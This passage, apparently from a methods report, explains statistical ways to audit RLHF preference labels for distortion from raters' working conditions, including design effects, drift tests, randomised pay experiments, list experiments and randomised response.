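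Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics, income and other traits explained almost none of the variation in raters' ratios, so an auditor cannot use a demographic profile in place of repeated items.

#### Distortion that makes raters consistent

Repeat tests are good at finding random answers and unstable opinions, but they cannot detect a pressure that acts the same way each time. For example, an unhurried rater who compares the same two close responses and chooses the longer one 70% of the time will give the same answer twice 58% of the time. If a tight deadline makes that rater choose the longer one 95% of the time, repeat consistency rises to 90.5%. The test result improves even though the deadline has shifted the labels by 25 percentage points toward the longer response.

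### Labels that come in groups

A hundred labels from one person contain less information about a population than one label from each of a hundred people. Before comparing anything else, an auditor should measure how much this matters, which requires a statistical model along these lines:

label = overall level + item effect + rater effect + vendor effect + remainder

For choices between a warm answer and a terse one, the label is 1 if the rater chose the warm answer and 0 otherwise. The model usually uses log-odds instead of percentages. The item effect measures how appealing the warm answer was to raters in general. The rater effect measures how often this rater chooses warm answers compared with others who saw similar items. Estimating both requires raters who share items or receive them at random. Otherwise, a rater who happened to see the best warm answers will appear to prefer warmth.

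The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation that lies between groups:

intraclass correlation = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

When the overall share choosing the warm answer is near 50%, even a value of 0.05 between raters means that individual raters' shares typically differ from the average by 11 percentage points.

The name can be confusing because reliability studies usually calculate the correlation with items as the groups. *Counting on Consensus* describes six such versions, in which a high value means that raters agree about the items. When the groups are raters or vendors instead, a high value means that the labels depend on who gave them.

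The design effect converts the correlation into lost precision. If each group supplies n labels, grouping multiplies the variance of an estimated share by:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × intraclass correlation

Dividing the number of labels by the design effect gives the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. In the invented record from the section on working conditions, vendor B supplied 14,000 labels under a new code for every session, so the auditor cannot tell whether they came from 20 raters or 500. With a correlation of 0.05, the labels would be worth about 6,000 independent ones if they came from 500 raters and about 390 if they came from 20. The typical error in the vendor's share would be 0.6 points with 500 raters and 2.5 points with 20.

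Even a tiny correlation matters when groups are large. If vendor A's 26,000 labels came from ten teams of equal size, a correlation of 0.01 within teams would by itself produce a design effect of 27, making the labels equivalent to fewer than 1,000 independent ones. An auditor who accounts for correlation within raters but not within teams can therefore still be far too confident.

A high intraclass correlation shows that labels depend on the rater or the group, but not why. Honest differences in taste produce it as readily as differences in pressure, so it is poor evidence of distortion by itself, though nearly every other test depends on it.

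#### Do teammates agree more than they should?

Teammates who discuss items, copy each other or follow the same supervisor will agree more often than they would if they judged the items independently. To test for this, the auditor estimates how likely each rater is to choose each answer, using other teams' labels for the item and the rater's own record on other items. The residual is the difference between the actual label and this prediction. If teammates' residuals on the same item tend to have the same sign, the team shares an influence beyond the items and the raters' general tastes.

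In a hypothetical case, 60% of all raters choose the warm answer on every item, so two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time. In one team, 80% choose the warm answer, so teammates who worked separately would agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their shared taste for warmth accounts for 16 of the 23 extra percentage points, and the other 7 need another explanation.

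The auditor should also examine the 16 points, since the team's leader may have taught the raters that taste. Including rater effects removes this influence from the residuals, so the test is worth running both with and without those effects. To judge whether the excess could be chance, the auditor can shuffle raters between teams a thousand times, keeping each rater's labels together, and see how often the shuffled teams agree at least as much as the real ones.

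False alarms usually come from how a vendor forms teams. If one team consists of nurses and another of programmers, the nurses may agree with each other about medical answers without having spoken. It helps to compare teams with similar backgrounds and to check whether the excess agreement begins only after people join the team.

Comparing teams cannot reveal a pressure that affects them all equally. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell a case from an earlier paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, classified television shows by violence and focused on getting their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Comparing groups of coders would not have revealed the problem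 because they all followed the same scheme, but showing the results to a few ordinary viewers probably would have.

### Shifts on particular kinds of item

Working conditions may affect labels on only some items. A bonus for speed, for example, might change labels on long technical answers but not on short greetings. Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, can be used to detect this pattern. Testers use it to check whether pupils of equal overall ability but from different groups perform differently on a particular question. Similarly, an auditor can match raters on how often they choose warm answers to ordinary prompts, then check whether matched raters from two vendors differ on a particular type of prompt.

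| Share choosing the warm answer (invented) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | 55% | 55% |
| Prompts about grief | 60% | 72% |

The odds of choosing the warm answer to a grief prompt are 1.5 to 1 at vendor A and about 2.6 to 1 at vendor B, an odds ratio of 1.7. In Bradley–Terry terms, vendor B's labels add 0.54 to the warm answer's advantage, but only on these prompts. If grief prompts make up a tenth of the data, the vendors' overall shares of warm choices differ by 1.2 points, and a comparison of totals would probably miss the shift.

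Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this method for finding raters who interpret a criterion such as "helpful" differently. They note that survey researchers have repeatedly found questions that work differently across demographic and cultural groups. Its use in survey research makes it reasonable to hope that it will also help with preference data, but they did not apply it to PRISM or PluriHarms.

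Testing items one at a time seldom works. With 20 labels from each vendor on an item, the typical error in the difference is about 16 points, so only very large shifts would be detectable. If an auditor tests 1,000 items at the usual 5% level, about 50 will also look shifted by chance. A better approach is to choose a few item types in advance, based on what the suspected pressure should affect, and pool the items within each type.

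Matching hides a shift that affects all items equally. If vendor B's bonus leads its raters to choose the warm answer everywhere, they will be matched with raters at vendor A who like warmth, and no particular type of prompt will look unusual. False alarms commonly come from real differences between the groups of raters. For example, vendor B may have recruited in a country where a brisk reply to a bereaved person is rude.

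Related models, called rater-severity models, deal with scores instead of choices. They treat each score as the response's quality, minus the rater's severity, plus a remainder. Suppose response X gets 5 out of 7 from a lenient rater, and response Y gets 4 from a rater who normally scores 1.5 points lower. After adjustment, Y ranks above X. The adjustment matters when different raters scored the two responses. If the same rater scored both, severity cancels out and doesn't harm a reward model trained on which response scored higher.

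These models usually assume that a rater's severity stays constant. If a vendor introduces a penalty for missed faults and all its raters become harsher, a model fitted to the whole period will average each rater's severity before and after the change. Estimating severity separately for each month reveals the change, provided that the raters keep scoring some of the same items or comparable ones.

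### Drift within sessions and breaks at dated changes

If the dataset has timestamps, an auditor can compare each rater's choices over time. To measure drift, the auditor estimates how much each rater's choices change per hour worked that day, controlling for item type and length, and then averages these slopes across raters. Fatigue might appear as choices moving towards a 50/50 split, and growing reliance on a cue such as length might appear as raters choosing longer answers more often. The rater-state hypothesis predicts that raters will choose validating answers more often as they see more distressing prompts.

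Averaging all labels by hour, without following individual raters, can show drift where there is none. Suppose 100 raters start a shift and 40 are still working in the fourth hour. Those 40 choose the warm answer 62% of the time throughout their shift, and the other 60 choose it 50% of the time until they leave. The overall share rises from about 55% in the first hour to 62% in the fourth, even though no rater's choices have changed. A change in the tasks can also look like drift. Raters who pick their own tasks may leave the difficult ones until late, or do them first while they are fresh.

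Drift tests also miss any effect that is already fully present when the session begins. A rater who has been under strain for months may give answers that are as distorted at the start of the session as at the end.

Auditors can make a sharper comparison when a change in rules, pay or time limits has a known date, because they know when the labels should shift. Suppose a vendor announces a new pay rule on 1 April, and the share of labels favoring the warm answer rises from 52% in the 2,000 labels before that date to 57% in the 2,000 after it. The z-value is this difference divided by its typical error, and by convention a value above about 2 is hard to attribute to chance. The z-value depends greatly on who supplied the labels.

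| Who supplied the labels | Typical error of the 5-point difference | z-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people, one label each | 1.6 points | 3.2 |
| 20 raters before and 20 different ones after, 100 labels each | 3.8 points | 1.3 |
| 200 raters before and 200 different ones after, 10 labels each | 1.9 points | 2.6 |
| The same 20 raters before and after, who all react alike | 1.5 points | 3.3 |
| The same 20 raters, whose reactions vary by 8 points | 2.4 points | 2.1 |

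The table assumes a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater. In the second row, the design effect is therefore 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, which multiplies the typical error by its square root, 2.44. The true change could plausibly be between a fall of 2.5 points and a rise of 12.5. An analyst who ignored the grouping of labels by rater would report a highly significant effect of the pay rule, when the cause may be that the vendor hired a few people in April who like warm answers.

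The last two rows do better than the second because keeping the same raters removes their stable tastes from the comparison. The final row is more realistic than the one before it, since people rarely react identically to a new pay rule. The 8 points in that row are the standard deviation of their reactions.

Even a convincing break at the right date may have another cause, such as a new batch of prompts or a new model version in the same week. To check, the auditor can calculate the same before-and-after difference at 20 dates when nothing is known to have changed. If several of these dates also show shifts of 5 points, the shift on 1 April is not unusual. The auditor can also look at items the new rule should not have affected. For example, a rule that pays extra for long tasks should leave labels on short ones roughly unchanged.

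This test will miss changes that build up slowly. If raters take two months to learn what a new reviewer likes, the labels will shift gradually, with no break on the reviewer's first day. An auditor who knows that date can look for a change in the trend, but a gradual shift is easier than a sudden one to confuse with a gradual change in the prompts.

### Traces of how raters did the work

#### Response times

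A rater may label an item quickly because they are rushing, because the item is easy, or both. An auditor can control for the item's difficulty by comparing fast and slow labels on the same item, after adjusting for each rater's usual speed. If raters choose the longer answer in 65% of fast labels and 52% of slow ones, hurried raters may be using length as a cue. The auditor can also count the labels submitted in the last few seconds before a deadline and check whether they differ from earlier labels on the same items.

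The most common false alarm is treating all quick work as bad. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured reading time in a preference task and found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315). Difficult comparisons probably take longer and divide people more, so a vendor that deletes its fastest labels may be removing labels for the clearest comparisons.

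Slow work doesn't guarantee care either. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used all three minutes they had and still approved wrong answers. A rater may also open a task and then do something else, so the time between opening and submitting it is best treated as an upper limit on the time spent reading.

#### Position habits

If the software shows the two answers in random order, a careful rater should choose the first one about half the time. The average over all raters can hide a position habit, because raters who always choose the first answer cancel out those who always choose the second. The auditor therefore needs to calculate each rater's share of first-position choices and see how widely the shares vary. A rater with 100 labels and no habit has about a 96% chance of choosing the first answer between 40 and 60 times. In a pool of 310 such raters, around 11 would fall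 outside that range by luck, so finding 40 raters outside it would be a reason to investigate.

This test detects people who click without reading, but not those who follow a rule based on content, such as choosing the longer answer. It also requires a record of the order in which the answers appeared. If the software always put the newer model's answer first, an apparent preference for the first position might be a preference for the newer model.

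#### Scores bunched at a pass mark

When raters must reach a pass mark to keep working or earn a bonus, their check scores may cluster just above it. Suppose the mark is 80%, and about 40 raters would normally score 78% or 79% and another 40 would score 80% or 81%. If the record shows 12 and 68, about 28 raters have moved from just below the mark to just above it. The shortage below the mark suggests that raters are appealing against their scores or that a reviewer is being lenient. Raters may also ease off once they are sure of passing, as the model by Liu, Wang and colleagues predicts, but that would bring raters down from higher scores and wouldn't explain the shortage.

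The gap may also have an innocent explanation. The vendor may have dismissed everyone who scored below 80% and deleted their records, or the test may have been short, since a ten-question test has no possible scores between 70% and 80%. Bunching shows that the pass mark affects behaviour on the check, but not that it affects labels on ordinary items. To test for that effect, the auditor can compare the ordinary labels of raters just above and just below the mark, before and after they learned their scores. Looking for bunching does not work under linear pay, because there is no mark for scores to cluster around.

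#### Reading behaviour

de Langis and colleagues recorded what raters read as well as what they chose. They took 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public dataset and had three people label each one. The 300 participants, recruited through Prolific, each received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The software blurred all the text except the small area under the cursor, so the cursor's path showed roughly where each person was reading and for how long.

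In 54% of trials, participants returned to a section they had left. They went back to the response they would choose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26%, and to the response they would reject in 25%. They also skipped an average of 22 words in rejected responses and 16 in chosen ones, mostly near the end. The researchers conclude that people often make up their minds partway through.

Raters may penalize a mistake in the last paragraph of a response less than the same mistake in the first. An auditor can test for this without tracking cursors by comparing how often raters catch early and late errors in golden questions. If raters catch far fewer of the late errors after a time limit tightens, they have probably stopped reading to the end.

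Re-reading was more common among participants who agreed with each other, while going back and forth between the two responses was more common among those who disagreed. De Langis and colleagues suggest that re-reading reflects careful review and leads to better labels, and that going back and forth reflects indecision. The second interpretation is persuasive, but the first treats agreement as a sign of quality, which is risky for preferences. People may also re-read to reassure themselves about a choice they have already made.

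The tests treated pairs of participants as independent, but each item supplied up to three pairs and each person labelled ten items. The design effect applies here as well, so the true p-values are probably larger than the reported ones. The differences are small. Participants who disagreed moved between sections 2.56 times on average, against 2.42 for those who agreed. The proportion of words read hardly differed, so skimming by itself did not predict disagreement.

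The study found no overall preference for the first or second response. But its raters were volunteers who did ten items with no reported deadline, using an interface that some people in a pilot said slowed them down. A rater on the two-hundredth item of the week may well behave differently. Few vendors will have cursor records. Those that monitor workers' screens may have something similar, but using it for an audit would raise privacy questions.

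### Comparing one dataset with another

An auditor can also check whether a preference that is strong in one dataset appears in others. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for agreement with the user, using samples from three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of an open website that compares models. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four responses.

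A language model graded how far each response validated the user's claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a separate check on 299 examples, the grader agreed with the majority of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The main statistic is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the other response, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

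| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Part of the difference between datasets comes from the response pairs rather than the people choosing between them. Some datasets contained many more pairs in which both responses were equally agreeable, and a choice between two such responses cannot show a preference for agreement. When these ties are excluded, the apparent gap between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena disappears, with the more agreeable response winning 59% of the time in both, compared with 52% in Community Alignment.

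A different mix of prompts could explain that, since it is appropriate to agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated the claims by type. Even within one broad category, moral or interpersonal claims that were invalid, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. As the user's claim became more consequential, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

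Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the projects put people in different roles by collecting labels in different ways. Someone voting on an open website picks what they like, whereas someone taking part in a project about diverse values may think harder about whether the user deserves agreement. This explanation is plausible, and it would make the difference an effect of the instructions and setting. But the people, the prompts and the models that wrote the responses also differed, so the comparison does not establish that working conditions caused the difference. It does show that people's preference for agreement varies between collections, so an auditor should not assume that what holds in one holds in another.

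Comparing datasets is most useful for identifying which ones may be distorted. If a dataset favours agreement, length or warmth far more than similar collections do, it is worth examining with the other tests. The comparison can't reveal a bias that all the collections share. False alarms usually occur because the raters in each collection saw different material.

Having new people label the same items removes that difference. De Langis and colleagues' participants chose the same response as Anthropic's original raters 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement Anthropic reported between its researchers and raters. An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements favor one kind of response, so an auditor who relabels items should also compare how often the new and original raters chose the warm, long or agreeable response. At 59% agreement, the two groups will have chosen it equally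 often if their disagreements are evenly split, but their rates could differ by as much as 41 points if the disagreements all go the same way.

### When each vendor has its own workforce

When every vendor has its own raters, all these tests have difficulty separating the effects of a vendor's working conditions from differences between raters. Suppose vendor A pays by the hour and its raters choose the warm answer 54% of the time, while vendor B pays by the task and its raters choose it 62% of the time. The difference of 8 percentage points could come entirely from pay or entirely from the people each vendor hired. Pay could also account for 12 points, if vendor B's raters would have chosen the warm answer 4 points less often than vendor A's under the same pay rule.

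Collecting more labels would measure the 8-point difference more precisely, but it would not show how much comes from working conditions and how much from the workforce. A more elaborate model would not show this either, because its vendor effect combines the two in a single number, and any split of that number fits the data equally well. Adjusting for age, country or education helps only to the extent that these traits predict a taste for warmth. Having several vendors on each pay rule would help average out differences between workforces, but most projects use only a few vendors, and the vendors that pay by the task may all recruit from the same kinds of places.

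The most promising existing records are those of raters who have worked for both vendors. Suppose an auditor finds ten such raters, each with 100 labels from each vendor, and the effect of moving varies by about 8 points between raters. Their average change would then have a typical error of about 3.3 points, which might be enough to tell whether the 8-point gap between the vendors comes from the raters or from the vendors themselves. This comparison requires rater codes that match across companies. Raters who move may also be unusual, for example because they were unhappy with the first vendor.

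Even a clear result from these ten raters would show only the combined effect of vendor B's conditions, because their pay rule, time limit, guidelines and supervisor would all have changed on the same day. To isolate the effect of the pay rule, someone would have to randomly assign different pay rules to comparable raters and keep everything else the same, which is impossible for labels that already exist.

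## Testing with experiments built into data collection

An experiment can measure how much of the invented gap between vendor A (hourly pay, 54% warm answers) and vendor B (pay per task, 62%) comes from the pay rule, which the comparison of vendors could not do. Suppose vendor B picks half of its raters at random and pays them by the hour. If they choose the warm answer 57% of the time and the others stay at 62%, the pay rule accounts for 5 points among B's raters. The remaining 3 points come from other differences between the vendors, such as whom they hired.

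Random assignment makes the two groups of raters alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Chance may still put more raters who prefer warm responses in one group, but the standard error of the difference accounts for that. Adjusting existing labels for age or education does not protect against unrecorded differences between raters.

The experiment estimates this quantity:

effect of a condition = share choosing A if the whole pool worked under it − share choosing A if the whole pool worked without it

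A rater cannot work with and without a deadline at the same time, so each group is used to estimate what the other would have done. The comparison gives an average effect, which can be zero even when many labels have changed, if the deadline pushes as many raters towards A as towards B. It therefore helps to estimate the effect separately for close and clear comparisons, and for any type of item where the auditor expects a shift.

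The auditor should analyze all raters in their randomly assigned groups, including those who ignore the rule or do little work. Raters who quit are harder to handle. If a deadline drives out 30 of 200 slow readers and only five people leave the other group, the remaining raters are no longer comparable. The auditor should therefore report how many people left each group and how many tasks expired, next to the main result.

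### Comparisons worth running

Four comparisons cover the pressures raters describe most often. In each, the auditor changes one condition and keeps the items, instructions and response order the same.

| Comparison | What else to keep equal | Likely sign of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for matching the majority, or flat pay | Average earnings | The more predictable answer gains, mainly on close items |
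| Time cap, or none | Hourly pay | Longer or neater answers gain where checking takes time |
| Reviewer sees the rater's name, or sees no name | How closely reviewers check the work | Named raters choose what the reviewer is likely to favour |
| Reviewer feedback, or grading without feedback | How much work reviewers grade | The groups drift apart as feedback accumulates |

Removing a time cap does little if raters are paid by the task, since they still lose money by reading slowly. The second comparison therefore works best under hourly pay. The third comparison works only if raters believe their answers are anonymous, so the auditor should ask them afterwards whether they believed this.

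One experiment can test all four conditions. Each is either on or off, which gives 16 combinations, and the software assigns every rater to one of them. Half of the raters have a bonus, half have a time cap, and so on, so each label contributes to all four comparisons. Running four tests makes a false finding more likely. The simplest remedy is to divide the usual 5% significance level by four, which requires about 42% more labels.

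The auditor can also add consistency checks to the experiment. Ghafouri and colleagues say such checks need repeated items across sessions to find non-attitudes, reworded versions of the same item to find constructed preferences, and randomised presentation to find people who settle for the first acceptable answer. The auditor can then compare the results between experimental groups. If raters with a time cap choose the first response more often than raters without one, the cap has made them less careful.

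### Results from other paid work

Published experiments on pay mostly concern questions with a right answer. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for online workers who analysed content. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, report that four of the fourteen schemes in that study tied pay to performance, and that only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made a significant difference. Shaw and colleagues reportedly concluded that workers facing this penalty think about what others would answer, and so judge more objectively. This is useful when workers classify websites, but it would worry an auditor when workers are supposed to report their own preferences.

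Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) tested a match bonus more directly in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to count the phones, cameras and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read a false hint that images contained 60 such devices on average. The table shows how far the average count was from 34.

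| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with the false hint |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.05 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| $0.01, plus $0.04 for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| $0.01, plus $0.01 for a match near the hint or $0.06 for a match elsewhere | not tested | 0.8 |

If workers expected others to follow the hint, the match bonus should have pulled answers towards 60. Instead, the error was lower with the bonus, but not statistically significantly so. Only the third scheme, which paid more for unexpected matches, clearly beat flat pay.

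This is mild evidence against the idea that match bonuses always make people follow the crowd. But the workers could count the devices, so the true number was a natural answer to agree on. Raters comparing two chatbot replies of similar quality have nothing to count. The flat-pay result is also unstable. When Faltings and colleagues repeated that version with a payment of $0.01, the error after the false hint was only 2.8, smaller than the error with the match bonus.

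The best model for an auditor's experiment is *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which varied the layout of the task but not the pay. The study randomly assigned 917 people in the United States to one of five layouts for labelling tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets for a fixed hourly wage. All five groups labelled the same 3,000 tweets, and each tweet received three labels per group.

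| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

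Screen design alone produced gaps of up to 6.7 points in hate speech labels. It also affected what models learned. Classifiers that Kern and colleagues trained on labels from the single-screen layout were the least accurate at predicting offensive language across the combined test data. The researchers reasonably did not treat any layout as the correct one, since the tweets had no agreed answers to test against.

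The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a t-value of 5.93 for the 1.4-point gap in hate speech between the two layouts with two screens per tweet. With about 9,000 labels in each group, a gap of that size would give a t-value of only about 2, even if every label were independent. Adjusting for the fact that raters gave dozens of labels each would normally lower it further. The 6.7-point gap would remain statistically significant after this adjustment under plausible assumptions.

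### Assigning raters or whole teams

An auditor should normally randomise raters rather than individual labels. A rater who gets a bonus on every other item is likely to carry habits from one item to the next and will soon notice the test.

When raters influence each other, assigning them to conditions individually can hide part of an effect. Suppose reviewer feedback makes raters choose the warm answer 6 percentage points more often. If half of each team gets feedback and passes on what it learned, the other half may shift by 3 points. The measured difference would then be 3 points, half the true effect. Assigning whole teams to feedback or no feedback avoids this, as long as the teams don't share a reviewer or a chat group.

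A match bonus makes one rater's pay depend on another's answer, even if they have never met. The software should therefore pair raters only with colleagues in the same group. Otherwise, raters with a bonus would be predicting the answers of colleagues who have no reason to follow the majority, and the test would not measure the pressure that builds when everyone has the same incentive.

Recruitment can also undo the randomisation. If a vendor advertises one project with a bonus and another without, raters will pick the one they prefer. Ho and colleagues avoided this by first paying Mechanical Turk workers $0.05 to agree to receive notices of future tasks. They then randomly assigned 800 of them to four pay schemes and sent each a link that opened only the task with their assigned scheme. Similar numbers completed the work under each scheme, so there was no sign that pay had changed who took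 part.

### Separating conditions from people

An auditor who assigns conditions only within the rater pool can measure process distortion but not the selection effect. To estimate both, the auditor also needs a random sample of the target population. Half of each group works under production conditions and half under neutral ones. The invented figures below show the share of people who chose response A.

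| Who rates | Production conditions | Neutral conditions | Effect of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater pool | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Population sample | 73% | 55% | 18 points |
| Difference between people | 7 points | 11 points | |

The dataset comes from the pool under production conditions, so it shows 80%. The developer wanted to know the population's preference under neutral conditions, which is 55%. There are two ways to split the 25-point gap.

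Removing the pressure and changing the people together lower the share from 80% to 55%, but the split between process distortion and selection depends on which change comes first. Removing the pressure first lowers the share to 66%, so process distortion accounts for 14 points and selection for the remaining 11. If changing the people comes first, the share falls to 73%, which assigns 7 points to selection and 18 to process distortion.

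The order matters because production conditions shift the population sample by 4 points more than the pool. Much of this difference may arise because the pool already chooses A 66% of the time, so it has less room to move up. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the shifts are nearly the same: production conditions add 0.72 to A's advantage in the pool and 0.79 in the population sample. A larger difference on that scale would suggest that the two groups respond differently to production conditions, perhaps because experienced raters have learned to ignore the bonus.

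A developer who can improve working conditions but must keep the same raters should use the first order, because the change would remove 14 points and leave 11. A developer who can recruit new raters but not change their conditions should use the second, because new raters would remove only 7. The first order also fits the usual meaning of process distortion, which is about how the existing raters' answers change. Splitting the 4 points equally would give 16 for process distortion and 9 for selection, but these figures have no practical use.

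This design randomly assigns people to conditions, but not to the rater pool, so the 11 points include every difference between the pool and the public, including habits that raters learned on the job. A rater who was told for six months that warmth is good may keep choosing warm answers after the feedback stops. Testing new hires who have passed the screening test but not yet started work would help separate the effects of hiring from those of experience. If they choose A 58% of the time under neutral conditions, hiring explains 3 of the 11 points, and experience may explain the other 8.

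The population sample has weaknesses too. Some people will refuse an invitation to compare chatbot responses for an hour, and those who accept may have unusual tastes. Researchers can easily copy a bonus and a time cap, but they would struggle to reproduce a rater's fear of dismissal in members of the public, who have no rating job to lose. The 73% would therefore not include the effect of that fear.

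### How many labels it takes

The size of the experiment depends on the smallest difference the auditor wants to find. For shares near 50%, the number of independent labels is roughly:

labels per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

In this formula, p is the share choosing A and d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of d if it exists. For p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, the formula gives about 4,400 labels per group.

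Real labels are not independent, so the auditor multiplies this number by the design effect. The table assumes a correlation of 0.05 between labels from the same rater. The last row also assumes a correlation of 0.01 between labels from different raters on the same team.

| Design for detecting 3 points | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| One label from each rater | 4,400 | 4,400 |
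| 10 labels from each rater | 6,300 | 630 |
| 100 labels from each rater | 26,000 | 260 |
| 100 labels from each rater, with whole teams of 20 assigned together | 110,000 | 1,100 |

The last design needs about 55 teams in each group, which few vendors could supply. Collecting 10 labels from each rater instead of 100 would cut the number of labels to about 15,000 per group but raise the number of teams to more than 70. When whole teams are assigned to groups, adding teams helps far more than adding labels.

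These figures depend heavily on the assumed correlations. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, nobody has directly measured such a correlation among RLHF raters. An auditor with stable rater codes can estimate it from the project's existing labels, and should do so before deciding the size of the experiment.

Having each rater work under both conditions takes far fewer labels than using separate groups, because each rater's own taste cancels out. If each rater gives 50 labels with a time cap and 50 without, and their reactions to the cap vary by 8 points, detecting a 3-point effect would take about 140 raters and 14,000 labels. Separate groups would need 520 raters and 52,000 labels. The software should randomise which condition comes first, but habits can still carry over from one to the other, and every rater will notice the change.

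Large effects take far fewer labels to detect. A 14-point shift needs about 200 independent labels per group. Distinguishing the 14-point effect in the pool from the 18-point effect in the population sample would take around 4,100 independent labels in each of the four cells.

The experiment on golden questions by Liu, Cai and colleagues had 315 ordinary labels in each group. A study of close preferences with that many labels could reliably detect only shifts of about 11 percentage points or more, even if all the labels were independent. A finding of "no significant difference" would therefore not rule out a smaller distortion that still matters.

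### When raters are afraid to answer openly

Some raters may report a preference they do not hold because they fear the consequences of an honest answer. For example, a rater may prefer a blunt reply but choose a gentle one because a reviewer has marked down blunt choices before. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he describes how people misrepresent what they want under social pressure, which can make an unpopular view or government look popular.

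Comparing named with anonymous raters measures distortion from pressure only if raters trust the promise of anonymity. A rater whose employer takes screenshots has little reason to trust it. Survey researchers have developed methods in which a person's answer doesn't reveal what they think, so they are protected even from someone who sees every answer.

#### List experiments

A list experiment asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which ones. Chance decides who gets the ordinary list and who gets the same list with a sensitive statement added. The estimate is a simple difference:

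share for whom the sensitive statement is true = mean count with it − mean count without it

For raters, the ordinary statements might be "I worked at the weekend", "I rated an answer about cooking" and "I used a second screen". The sensitive one might be "I chose an answer I thought was worse because a reviewer would want it". If raters say that an average of 1.40 statements are true without the sensitive statement and 1.72 with it, an estimated 32% of raters have done this.

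This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 raters in each group, the typical error would be about 6 points, compared with 1.5 points if all 1,000 answered a direct question honestly. The method also does not protect a rater who answers "four" to a list of four, so the ordinary statements should rarely all be true of one person.

Political scientists have used list experiments to find out whether Russians tell pollsters the truth about Vladimir Putin. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran several in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that most of his popularity was real.

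The same team later became more doubtful about the method. In *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023), they reported newer list experiments in which estimated support for Putin was well below the level in direct answers. Fear could explain the gap, but so could artificial deflation, where people undercount when a list gets longer, even if the added statement is harmless. If the longer list makes people miss one true statement in every ten lists, the estimate falls by 10 points even if nobody is hiding their views.

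An auditor can check for deflation with a placebo list, which adds a harmless statement known to be true of a certain share of raters. If platform records show that 60% of raters worked on a Monday but the list experiment estimates 50%, undercounting has probably lowered the estimate by 10 points. The same error in the question about reviewers would make raters look more honest than they are, because a low count there indicates less falsification.

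A list experiment also gives only one number for a group and produces no usable preference labels. An auditor could put "I prefer response A" on a list, but would need hundreds of raters for each pair of responses. The method is better suited to estimating how common falsification is than to recovering true preferences across a dataset.

#### Randomised response

Randomised response can apply to the preference question itself. In Stanley Warner's 1965 version, a private random draw decides whether a person responds to a statement or to its opposite. A rater could privately draw a card from a shuffled deck, reporting the true preference if the card is marked "true", which happens with probability p, and the reverse otherwise. An observer who sees the answer "A" cannot tell which kind of card the rater drew.

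If π is the true share preferring A, the observed share λ is:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose the truthful card comes up with probability 0.7 and 46% of reports favour A. The estimated share of raters who actually prefer A is (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 40%. If the same raters chose A 55% of the time when a reviewer could see their answers, the 15-point difference would suggest that many were hiding a preference for B.

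The random draws add noise, so in this example the method needs about 6.5 times as many labels as honest direct answers to reach the same precision. A value of p closer to 0.5 protects raters better but adds more noise.

The estimate also depends on raters following the card. Some who draw the reverse card will still report their true choice because they dislike reporting one they think is wrong. If all of them did so and 40% of raters preferred A, 40% of reports would favor A, but the formula would give an estimate of 25%. The auditor can test compliance by including comparisons with an obvious answer, where 70% of reports should be right if everyone follows the card. If 85% are right, half of the raters who drew the reverse card ignored it.

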